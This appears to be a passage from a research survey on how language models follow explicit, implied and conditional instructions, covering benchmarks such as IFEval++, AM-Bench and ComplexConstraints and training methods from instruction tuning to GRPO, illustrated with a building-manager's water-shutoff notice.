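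Attention steering is less strict. It increases the weights on the instruction's tokens while the model writes, then rescales all the weights so that they still add up to 1. If a constraint receives 5% of a head's attention and the system multiplies its weights by four, its share rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%. According to Kwon and colleagues, Venkateswaran and Contractor showed in 2025 that changing these weights can improve instruction following. Improvement after changing the weights is more direct evidence that attention matters than a correlation between weights and failures.

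Steering could help when a model has the skill to follow an instruction but the instruction has too little influence, as when the model slips back into its usual style late in a long answer. It doesn't need a program that can recognise violations, so it could also be applied to tone. But it won't teach a model to count, and if too much attention to constraints interferes with solving problems, stronger steering could make more answers wrong.

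## Implied, conditional and subtly worded instructions

Blocking a word or repeating a constraint helps only if somebody has worked out what the constraint is. The manager's word limit is plain, but other instructions need careful reading. People call these instructions nuanced, which can mean that they are implied, conditional or subtly worded.

One is to infer what the user left unsaid. Suppose the manager also pastes in the tenant list, which records that someone on the third floor has dialysis at home. Dialysis uses a lot of water, so this tenant needs a warning well before the others. A good answer would point this out to the manager but keep it out of the notice, which the whole building will read.

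Another is to apply a condition or exception only where it holds. The manager might want separate notices for the apartments and the ground-floor shops, and write, "If the shutoff lasts more than four hours, offer bottled water, except to shops that don't serve food." If the shutoff lasts five hours, the café should get the offer but the shoe shop shouldn't, and if it lasts only three, nobody should.

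The last is to notice when a small change of wording changes the request. If a notice is 140 words long, "Cut the notice by 50 words" leaves 90 words, while "Cut the notice to 50 words" leaves 50.

In all three cases, a careful reader would settle on one answer, whereas an ambiguous instruction has two fair readings. If the plumber turns the water off from 9 to 11:30 and again from 12 to 2:30, the shutoff lasts five hours in total but never more than two and a half at a time, so it's unclear from the four-hour rule whether to offer water. The model should ask, or choose a reading and tell the manager which one it chose. But asking whether "by 50 words" means "to 50 words" would waste the manager's time.

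### What models fill in for themselves

A prompt is underspecified if it leaves out something that matters to the answer. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models fill such gaps correctly. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements. Programs and judge models then checked the answers against all 20.

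Models met unstated requirements almost without fail in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Good format varies little between tasks, so training can teach models to use it by default. Conditional requirements matter only in some situations, which the model has to recognise without being prompted.

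A model that correctly guessed an unstated requirement could also stop meeting it after an update. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Drops of more than 20% after an update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem, because models follow long lists less reliably. Models met 98.7% of requirements given one at a time, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when a prompt stated 19 of them. Newer models probably guess better, but behavior that no instruction specifies can still change between versions.

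Most of those requirements were good practice for a type of job. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested needs that depend on the user's situation. Agents operated simulated phone apps in 205 scenarios, each with a short request and a hidden requirement that the agent could discover by exploring the simulation. A user who says "Delete old documents to free up space" doesn't want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. A user who turns on Do Not Disturb at a medical appointment may still need to receive calls from emergency contacts.

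The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, which lowers the scores, as it does in AdvancedIF. They also required at least one leading model to have passed, which is good evidence that models could discover the hidden needs. The judge was another version of GPT-5.2, so the size of GPT-5.2-pro's lead is less certain than the overall difficulty of the scenarios.

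### When the model should ask

A model can't infer every missing detail. If the work order has no date, only the manager can supply one. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), earlier research by Herlihy and colleagues found that models respond to underspecified requests in several ways, including hedging, refusing and asking for clarification.

How often agents ask for clarification varies widely by model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three agents underspecified office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's came 50% of the way through. By then, an agent may have based much of its work on a wrong guess.

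The most systematic experiment on missing information is *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was fully specified. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. It ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

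An unclear goal lowered the share of tasks completed by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance with the constraints by 73.0 points. Agents without clear rules still finished the job, but in a way that the user would have forbidden. Leaving information out lowered success more than making it ambiguous, whether the information concerned the goal, the context or the constraints.

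Huang and colleagues hold agents to the original rules even in versions that don't mention them, so the average fall of 73 points combines two kinds of violation. Some of the rules were arbitrary, and an agent can't obey those unless it has been told about them. Others were rules that a sensible person might infer, such as staying out of files that hold credentials, and breaking those is a real failure of judgement.

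Agents that asked a question got no reply, so Huang and colleagues estimated what a reply would have been worth:

estimated gain = *C* × (*F* − *J*)

Here *C* is the share of runs in which the agent asked, *J* is its success rate in those runs, and *F* is its success rate on the same tasks with full information. If an agent asks in 20% of runs, and a reply would raise its success rate in those runs from 10% to 80%, the gain is 14 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the reply supplies all the missing information and that the agent then does as well as if it had known it from the start.

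By this estimate, replies would help complete a lot of unfinished work but prevent few violations. This is probably because an agent can't proceed without a goal but has no sign that a rule is missing. Stating prohibitions is therefore especially important, since agents are unlikely to ask about them. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so developers may be able to make them ask more often without retraining.

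Agents also have trouble resolving ambiguity consistently. On CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of ordinary tasks but only 46% of those that required it to resolve an ambiguity. GPT-5's scores were 66% and 36%.

### Conditions that depend on each other

A single condition is easy to check. In professional work, one condition often determines whether another applies. Surge AI built the ComplexConstraints benchmark to test this, with 75 prompts written by experts and 1,559 criteria, or about 21 per prompt, graded by a judge model. Besides explicit, negative and implied constraints, it has three other types:

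- conditional constraints, such as an automatic refund for customers with a low balance unless their fraud score is too high
- planning constraints, which need one arrangement that suits everything, such as a film schedule that fits five actors and the available daylight
- multistep constraints, where an early mistake spoils the later steps, as in converting an expense to another currency before applying a daily cap

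In one prompt, the owner of an Indian restaurant needs a weekly staff schedule that meets 18 constraints. They cover the languages staff need in the dining room and kitchen, religious restrictions on preparing pork, a dishwasher for every night shift, days off, minimum staffing for each shift, and extra dining-room staff whenever a new employee is training.

Suppose the model puts a trainee on Friday evening. This triggers the rule about extra staff, but the only free server has Fridays off. If the model moves the trainee to Thursday, Thursday needs the extra person instead, and Friday may fall below its minimum. If it fills the Friday gap with a cook who can also serve, the cook left in the kitchen may not be able to prepare pork. Each change can trigger a rule that didn't apply before, so the model has to recheck the whole schedule every time.

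The pork rule also shows that it is hard to write a fair criterion for an implied instruction. Surge AI says a scheduler should know, without being told, to keep staff with religious dietary restrictions away from pork preparation. That is a sensible default, but some people who don't eat pork are willing to handle it. The safest answer would be to assign someone else and tell the owner why.

When Surge AI released the benchmark, the top models scored under 40%. This is good evidence that they failed at such work, but weaker evidence that they misunderstood nuanced instructions, because a model could understand exactly when each rule applies and still be unable to solve the scheduling puzzle. Asking it separately which rules apply on Friday would help distinguish the two problems. Surge AI sells training data and built 1,000 training examples to accompany the benchmark, so it benefits if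 developers see this as a weakness in their models.

Scores have since risen a lot. Nanonets' *Complex Constraints*, which promotes the company's own system, reproduces Surge AI's ranking of 3 June 2026, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, passing 40.4% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 second with 38.7%. In late 2026, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page ranked Gemini 4 Hydrogen first with 73.7%, Gemini 4 Neon second with 72.9% and GPT-6 Astra fourth with 70.8%. Surge AI had earlier listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.2%.

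The later ranking doesn't define its score, but it is probably also a task-level pass rate. A model that passed 40% of tasks with 21 criteria each must have met most of the criteria, so 73.7% would be a poor result if it were the share of criteria met. The pass mark might have changed, though. On Surge AI's tax benchmark, for example, an attempt passes if it meets 95% of the criteria, which would allow one miss out of 21.

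If both rankings require a response to meet every criterion, and if misses are independent, the leading model's miss rate per criterion fell from about 4.3% to 1.5%. The order of the leading models is less informative, because with 75 prompts a score near 70% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

### A few words' difference

IFEval++ tests whether a model that follows an instruction once will follow it again after small changes. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, began with IFEval's 541 prompts and had a language model write nine "cousin prompts" for each. A request for a blog post about sleep "with at least 400 words" shows the three methods they used:

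- Three of the nine prompts reword the request without changing what it asks.
- Three add a distractor, an extra constraint that doesn't conflict with the original ones, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program doesn't score the distractor.
- Three change the constraint or the task slightly, such as asking for "around 450 words".

A second model filtered out faulty prompts, and in trials it caught more than 99% of those with deliberate errors. The main measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 groups in which a model passes all ten prompts. Dong and colleagues presented the study in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, but the 46 models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

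The table shows results for the most and least reliable of the open and proprietary models. Each of the three middle columns gives the percentage of groups in which the model passed the original prompt and all three cousins of that kind.

| Model | Original prompt | With rewordings | With distractors | With changed constraints or tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
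| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5's score fell by 18.3% of its original value and Qwen3 0.6B's by 61.8%. Part of the drop occurs because a model must pass all ten prompts in a group. If failures were independent, GPT-5's ordinary accuracy would predict success in only 66% of groups, but it succeeded in 78.4%. The low scores therefore reflect how often a user who makes ten similar requests would get at least one bad answer, and don't show that cousin prompts are much harder than the originals.

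Dong and colleagues also gave four models each original prompt ten times, with the usual randomness in their answers. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten attempts on 85.6% of prompts, whereas it passed every prompt in 71.0% of the groups of cousin prompts. Most of its drop from 92.1% to 71.0% therefore seems to come from differences between prompts rather than from chance.

Plain rewording reduced performance the least, so the stronger models are fairly good at recognising the same instruction in different words. Changed constraints and distractors were harder. But this doesn't show that models overlook the changes, because "around 450 words" is also harder to satisfy than "at least 400". Checking how each answer failed would be a better test. A 600-word post would have satisfied the old wording, which suggests that the model missed the change, while a 380-word post suggests that it counted badly.

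A pilot experiment with Qwen3 8B gives clearer evidence of instability. Changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many answers fail, even though any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second. The model therefore couldn't have failed for lack of ability.

Text unrelated to the constraint can also affect how reliably a model follows it. Giving a model a persona in the system prompt lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and a system prompt that encouraged it to follow instructions didn't help.

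### Comparing models with people

Models' mistakes would look less serious if people made the same ones. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, compared models with people on a simple task. The task usually gives two sentences and asks whether the first implies the second. In the misleading version, the researchers put a different question between the sentences and chose examples for which the two questions had opposite answers.

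One passage said that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe. The question asked whether the passage had many words in common with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The right answer is yes, but someone who slips back into the usual task would say no, because the sentence is false.

People generally answered the question they were asked. The instruction-tuned models T0++ and Flan-T5, and to a lesser extent GPT-3.5, often did the usual task instead, judging whether the first sentence implied the second. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied a lot between questions. In another version, the text between the sentences was an irrelevant remark, such as a complaint about zoning, and both people and models tended to fall back on the usual task. This is reasonable when there is no usable instruction, and people handle underspecified requests the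 same way.

This evidence comes from older models and doesn't establish how current ones perform. The human baseline is also fairly high, because Webson and colleagues paid extra for correct answers and excluded 93 participants who had answered too fast. Each person began with a single short question, which is much easier than a schedule with 18 constraints. Surge AI's announcement of ComplexConstraints reports no human score, and a busy restaurant manager would probably miss some of its criteria too.

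### When raters disagree

Some nuanced instructions can be scored objectively, even though people disagree about what such instructions require. For example, a program can tell whether a model cut a notice by 50 words or to 50 words. For instructions that do need a rater, how to interpret disagreement depends on its source.

Suppose two raters disagree about whether a notice handles bottled water correctly. If the shutoff is split into two periods, one rater may add the hours together while the other doesn't. Both readings are fair, so a failing mark reflects the rater's reading rather than the model's skill. Or the raters may agree that the notice must offer water but disagree about whether "Water will be available in the lobby" is an offer. That disagreement does reveal a small weakness in the model, which could have written a clear offer. Or one rater may have misread the work order, in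 which case the disagreement isn't evidence about the instruction or the model.

Researchers can separate these cases by having raters write down what the instruction requires before they see any answers. If their lists differ, the problem lies in the instruction or in the raters' own preferences. If the lists match but the verdicts differ, either the answer is borderline or a rater has made a mistake. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that when a verifier's verdicts are unstable, the requirement is probably ambiguous or badly stated.

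Their own judge models agreed with people 95.6% of the time in a sample, so raters can be consistent about requirements that need judgement. But this figure measures agreement on whether an answer meets a requirement, not on whether the requirement belonged in the test. Yang and colleagues kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators considered important, so a model could lose marks for ignoring one person's preference. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, by contrast, required reviewers to agree unanimously. This makes their scenarios fairer, but it leaves out the cases on which sensible people differ, where a user most needs the model to ask for clarification.

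A score can also be wrong despite perfect agreement. IFEval's programs return the same result every time, but Dong and colleagues found prompts for which that result was wrong. One prompt required the letter "o" at least six times, but its program checked for fewer than six. Another required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and to use no commas.

Raters can score a response even when the instruction is truly ambiguous. Those who prefer different readings can still agree that there are two, then check whether the model asked which was meant or stated its assumption. A benchmark that accepts only one reading limits the average score a model can reach. If 10% of its prompts have two equally fair readings, a model that understood everything and guessed on those prompts would average 95%, losing five points because of how the benchmark is scored.

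## Training on example answers and human preferences

Developers use people's judgements to train models as well as to score them. The example answers in instruction tuning and people's choices between answers in preference training don't identify which part of an answer met which constraint, so the model has to learn this from many cases.

### What a model can learn from each

Instruction tuning raises the probability of an example answer *y*, given the request *x* and the constraints *C*. It minimises

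−log P(*y* | *x*, *C*) = −Σₜ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *C*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *y*ₜ is the answer's *t*-th token. Every token has the same weight. If the example is a 138-word tenant notice, "Dear residents" counts as much as the offer of bottled water. Nothing marks the contractor's missing name as deliberate, or shows that 125 words would have been fine and 155 would not. The model can learn such rules only from many examples in which the answer changes with the constraint. It can also learn to ignore instructions. Google's *LearnLM* (2024), a project on AI tutors, found vague system prompts counterproductive in training because they didn't help the model predict the example answers.

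For a preference, suppose a rater compares two notices:

- Notice A has 141 words and meets all five of the manager's constraints, but it reads like a form: "Water service will be interrupted. Bottled water will be provided in the lobby."
- Notice B has 168 words and is warmer: "We know a morning without water is a nuisance, so we'll have bottled water waiting for you in the lobby." It breaks only the word limit.

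The rater prefers B, perhaps without counting the words, and the dataset records only that B won. A reward model *r* learns from such choices by minimising

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *y*₊ is the preferred answer and *y*₋ is the other. The function σ turns the difference in their rewards into the probability that a rater prefers *y*₊. If three in four raters choose B over A, the best fit gives B a reward log 3 (about 1.1) higher than A's.

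B is warmer, longer and over the limit, and one comparison can't show which of these differences led to the preference. Random differences average out over thousands of comparisons, but if warm answers are usually long, the reward model may learn to favour length even where the prompt limits it. Reinforcement learning would then produce more 168-word notices. DPO has the same problem because it uses the same formula, with *r* replaced by β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)). The logarithm measures how much more probable the answer is under the model being trained, π, than under the original, π₀, and the constant β sets the scale.

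Length seems to matter to raters. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 31.2% of raters' written reasons contained words about length or detail, such as "concise" or "thorough", and 16.5% contained words such as "helpful" or "instruction". These counts are crude, because a rater who complains about length may be enforcing a length limit in the prompt. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. It also found that raters who had to check for specific errors gave those errors more weight in their overall scores. Asking raters to check each constraint before choosing might therefore produce more useful preferences. *LearnLM* asked raters to judge how well answers followed the system prompt, and reinforcement learning on their judgements worked significantly better than instruction tuning.

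It isn't always obvious which answer is better. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, leaves open whether a poor answer that meets a constraint is better than a good one that misses it. It avoids the question by comparing answers from the same model, which tend to be similar in quality. For the manager, A is better because B needs to be shortened before it can be used.

### InstructGPT

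The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They worked at OpenAI and hired about 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3, a pretrained model, into InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. A reward model learned to predict their choices.
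3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning raised the reward of its answers. A penalty for moving too far from the step-one model limited how much it could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Since GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, these results show how much instruction tuning adds to a pretrained model, but they don't show that the smaller model was more capable.

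Raters also marked whether each answer satisfied the constraint in its prompt, such as a limit of two paragraphs. InstructGPT satisfied the constraint more often than GPT-3 and was less likely to miss the task entirely. These results combine all model sizes, so they don't show that the small model beat the large one on constraints.

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT still performed worse when a prompt had several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or one difficult constraint, such as a summary with a set number of sentences. It also accepted false premises and hedged when a question had a clear answer. They suspected that the hedging came partly from the feedback, because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims.

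The preferences were noisy too. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many such disagreements to taste, including how much detail or what layout a rater likes. If raters seldom choose an answer because it meets a particular constraint, these differences in taste can easily obscure that constraint's effect on the preferences.

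### Building data around constraints

Later researchers built training data in which constraints mattered more. One approach starts with a good answer and works out which constraints it already meets. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, used it to make 13,500 training items. Suppose an existing dataset contains the request "Write a guide for tenants on coping with a water shutoff" and a 412-word answer. A script counts the words and writes a limit whose range includes 412. Llama 3 70B reads the answer, proposes other constraints, then checks them and drops any that the answer doesn't meet. The method picks six to eight constraints at random and shuffles them, which might give this prompt:

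> Write a guide for tenants on coping with a water shutoff. Write for families with young children. Use between 380 and 450 words. Include the word "kettle". Keep the tone friendly. Divide the guide into five sections. End with a reminder to run the taps.

The 412-word answer stays the same. The model learns to write that answer from this prompt and, separately, to write the constraints when given the request and the answer.

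This approach doesn't need a model that can already satisfy six constraints at once, but it can only use constraints that existing answers happen to meet. Few of those answers were in the style of Shakespeare, for example, and the trained model was weak on style. The answers also weren't written to fit their word limits, so they don't show how to shorten a guide that is too long.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Conifer*, worked in the opposite direction. They had GPT-4 add constraints to real users' requests, in up to five levels of difficulty, and then answer them. The model being trained saw the levels in order within one conversation. GPT-4 often failed at the hardest level, so in some conversations it identified the constraints it had missed and answered again. In others, it explained how its answer met format and number constraints. Mistral 7B's task-level pass rate on IFEval was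 50.8% with both kinds of feedback, 44.2% without either, and 43.4% with no Conifer data.

Following constraints may make a model's answers less well written. Qi and colleagues had Llama 3 70B answer 100 requests, each with and without its constraints. With the constraints, a GPT-4o judge gave fewer answers full marks for qualities such as fluency and coherence. A model trained to imitate such answers may learn to follow constraints better but write less well.

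*Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoIF, which uses programs to select the answers. For a constraint such as "use the word 'kettle' at least twice", a model writes several checking programs and some test cases. AutoIF keeps a program if it is right on more than half of the test cases, and keeps a test case if more than half of the programs get it right. The model then translates each program back into an instruction, and AutoIF discards the constraint if this instruction contradicts the original. This should catch a program that checks for "at most twice", but it would miss a mistake repeated at every step. Answers that pass the programs' checks serve as examples, and they are also matched with answers that fail to form preference pairs.

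Two such answers may still differ in many ways unrelated to the constraint. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SPaR*, give the example of a story that must end with "The devil is in the details". If the answer that passes retells Little Red Riding Hood and the one that fails retells Hansel and Gretel, DPO may teach the model to prefer the first tale. SPaR has a second copy of the model, called the refiner, revise the failed answer with as few changes as possible. The refiner tries many revisions and keeps one that it judges correct. For the shutoff guide, it might cut a 470-word draft to 440 words and leave the rest unchanged.

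Cheng and colleagues tested this idea with stories that needed a set first and last sentence. Training on pairs with different stories made the model worse at including those sentences. In another test, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, and the correct answers happened to be in capitals. It learned to use capitals quickly but learned the count more slowly. Both results support the worry about the two notices, that a model can learn the wrong difference. But SPaR's refiner accepts too many of its own revisions. After three rounds, it judged 90.5% of them correct, while GPT-4o accepted 79.0%, so some of the answers marked correct in the pairs were probably wrong.

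*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* describes more recent methods that apply preferences to individual tokens or repeat DPO over several rounds. Other methods build preference pairs by scoring answers against a checklist. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) rewrites the prompts instead, because a vague prompt limits how good the preferred answer can be, which weakens the comparison.

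### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar constraints

The table shows task-level pass rates on IFEval with loose scoring.

| Method | Model | Before | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conifer | Mistral 7B | 43.4 | 50.8 | 52.3 |
| Constraint back-translation | Mistral 7B | 19.6 | 51.6 | 57.7 |
| AutoIF, with GPT-4's help | Qwen2 7B | 43.6 | 52.9 | 59.5 |
| SPaR | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77.6 | 75.4 | 79.9 |

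The models in these rows had different starting points. Back-translation began with a pretrained model, so any reasonable instruction tuning would have produced most of its gain. Conifer's baseline had already been trained on ordinary chats, so its smaller gain is more informative. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) reports 82.4% for SPaR and 52.3% for Conifer, but SPaR's model scored 77.6% before this training. 82.4% is also the score that Cheng and colleagues got by searching through revisions at answer time.

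SPaR raised the score under strict scoring by 7.4 points, from 70.6% to 78.0%, but by only 2.3 points under loose scoring. Most of the strict gain therefore came from answers that loose scoring already accepted, perhaps because the model stopped adding opening remarks or bold type.

None of these methods was tested on new types of constraint as directly as IFBench later allowed. Sun and colleagues came closest. They checked by hand that their 32 format and number constraints differed from those in the benchmarks. Even without the prompts that used these constraints, the model scored 48.6% on IFEval, so much of the gain seems to have come from other kinds of constraint. Dong, Lu and colleagues searched their data for text that overlapped with the benchmarks, which would find a copied prompt but not a new prompt with a familiar type of constraint, such as a ban on commas. Back-translation's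 scripts produced length, keyword and punctuation constraints, which IFEval also tests. SPaR's main results don't separate familiar types of constraint from new ones.

FollowBench gives some indirect evidence because many of its constraints are semantic. AutoIF, using GPT-4, raised Qwen2 7B's constraint-level pass rate by 16.0 points on IFEval but only 3.4 on FollowBench. Some of the skill transferred, but most of the improvement was on the kind of constraint used in training.

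Tülu 3's preference training, which used a broader mix of data, also helped less on unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues report that it raised the 8B model's score from 72.8% to 81.1% on IFEval, but only from 20.7% to 25.5% on IFBench, where the constraints are unfamiliar. The training improved answers overall much more than it improved compliance with those constraints, raising the score from 12.4 to 33.5 on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole answers with those of a reference model.

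### Comparing training methods on the same data

Few studies compare training methods on the same constraints and starting model. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from those that score above the group's average. They used the same prompts and checking programs for both methods, and started from two versions of Tülu 3 8B, one with only instruction tuning and one also trained with DPO.

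| Benchmark | Instruction-tuned model, then DPO | Instruction-tuned model, then GRPO | DPO model, then more DPO | DPO model, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 76.9 | 85.8 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO led by nine or ten points on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data. On IFBench's unfamiliar types it led by 3.4 and 1.3 points, or about ten and four prompts out of 300, and these smaller leads could be due to chance. The scores don't measure response quality, which Yoon and colleagues found tends to fall when the reward comes from program checks.

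DPO also had a disadvantage in this comparison. GRPO learned from the model's own answers, while the DPO pairs came from five other models. None of the five met every constraint on more than 26% of the prompts, and they mostly passed and failed the same ones, so the hard prompts yielded few pairs. The two answers in a pair could also come from different models, which adds the kind of irrelevant difference that SPaR removes. The result may therefore reflect the pairs as much as DPO itself. AutoIF had mixed results with pairs made from the model's own fresh answers. They beat ready-made pairs by 1.9 points on IFEval when Qwen2 72B supervised the training, but the difference was only 0.2 points when GPT-4 did.

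In the study that introduced IFEval++, Dong, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on cousin prompts with either instruction tuning or DPO, and DPO made it less reliable. They suggest this happened because DPO penalises an entire rejected answer, even one that met most of its constraints. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, may also have contributed. They used the same rate for both methods, whereas Qi and colleagues used a rate ten times lower for DPO than for instruction tuning.

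Comparisons on other tasks show no consistent winner. *RLSR* (2025) rewarded models for answers close in meaning to the examples. This method beat instruction tuning on the same data on an average of 13 of 18 benchmarks, though most of these tested general abilities. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that mistakes after instruction tuning followed common patterns in the training data more closely than mistakes after GRPO. But in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), instruction tuning beat GRPO on five reasoning benchmarks with the same model and questions, though the two used different amounts of computation.

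*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports the clearest reversal. It trained small models to answer from a supplied text instead of from memory, and DPO helped most, instruction tuning helped moderately and GRPO helped least. The models seldom gave the desired kind of answer at first, so GRPO had little to reward. A group of answers that all score the same provides no training signal for GRPO. If a model gets a prompt right 1% of the time, a group of 16 independent answers contains no correct one 85% of the time, compared with 3% of the time at a 20% success rate. Example answers and preference pairs can come from a better model or a person, so they can teach a constraint that the model almost never meets on its own. Reinforcement learning can then train the model to meet that constraint more consistently. This fits Pyatkin and colleagues' finding that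 GRPO reached its highest scores when it started from the model that had already had both kinds of training.

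## Rewards from programs that check the answer

A checking program can score any number of answers at almost no cost, so a model can practise on its own attempts without people writing or comparing answers for it. *Tulu 3* (2024) applied this idea to instruction following. It took requests from the instruction-tuning data of its predecessor, Tülu 2, added constraints from IFEval's list, and rewarded answers that passed the checks. In tests by Pyatkin and colleagues, this final stage of training, which also covered maths, raised the 8B model's score by only 1.3 points on IFEval and 3.4 on IFBench. Later training methods raised scores far more with the same kind of reward, but the answers themselves often got worse.

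### One update with four answers

Most of these recipes use GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a less memory-intensive version of an older method, PPO. PPO trains a second network to predict how well the model will do. GRPO instead has the model answer the same prompt several times and uses the average score as the prediction.

Suppose the model writes four tenant notices. Programs can check four of the manager's constraints: the word limit, the ban on "unfortunately", the ban on the contractor's name, and (crudely) whether the words "bottled water" appear. The reward *r*ᵢ for notice *i* is the share of checks it passes, and its advantage is

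*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Here μ is 0.75 and σ is 0.177.

| Notice | Faults the programs find | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 words | None | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| 168 words | Too long | 0.75 | 0 |
| 145 words | Names the plumber | 0.75 | 0 |
| 170 words | Too long, opens with "Unfortunately" | 0.50 | −1.41 |

The update makes the first notice more probable and the last one less probable. The middle two each have a fault, but the update leaves them alone because they are average for the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, explains that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. So if the last notice had a well-worded offer of water, the update would make that wording less probable too. These errors average out only over many groups.

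The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is

(1/*G*) Σᵢ min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ)*A*ᵢ) − β × KL

Here *G* is the number of answers, and ρᵢ is the probability of answer *i* under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping keeps ρᵢ close to 1 so that one group can't change the model too much. KL measures how much the model differs from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

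Developers can also reward only answers that pass every check, as *Rufus-Air* (2026) does in an open recipe. The first notice would then get an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. This reward matches the strict definition of following an instruction, but it gives a notice with one fault the same score as a notice with two.

When rewards come from a handful of checks, dividing by σ hides how well the group did overall, as Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) point out in *MDP-GRPO*. Four notices with rewards of 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 would get the same advantages as those in the table. The division can also inflate small differences. If seven of eight answers meet all six constraints and the eighth misses one, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had missed all six. *Olmo 3* (2025) leaves out the division because it gives extra weight to prompts that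 are very easy or very hard. *MDP-GRPO* keeps it but adds a fixed standard of comparison and varies the randomness of the answers, which raised the task-level pass rate of a 3B model by up to five points over ordinary GRPO.

### Training on some constraints and testing on others

In their recipe, IF-RLVR, Pyatkin and colleagues attached up to six constraints to each request, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones called IFTrain. None of these 54 types is among IFBench's 58, so a gain on IFBench can't come from training on its constraints. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and the model wrote 16 answers to each.

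| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained only | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |

Tülu's 19-point gain on IFBench is about 57 of the 300 prompts, too many to be chance. It is also much larger than GRPO's gain in the comparison with DPO, where the same model reached only 30.6%. That comparison used only the 31,751 prompts that another model had already passed, so it left out many of the hardest prompts, which may be the ones a model learns most from.

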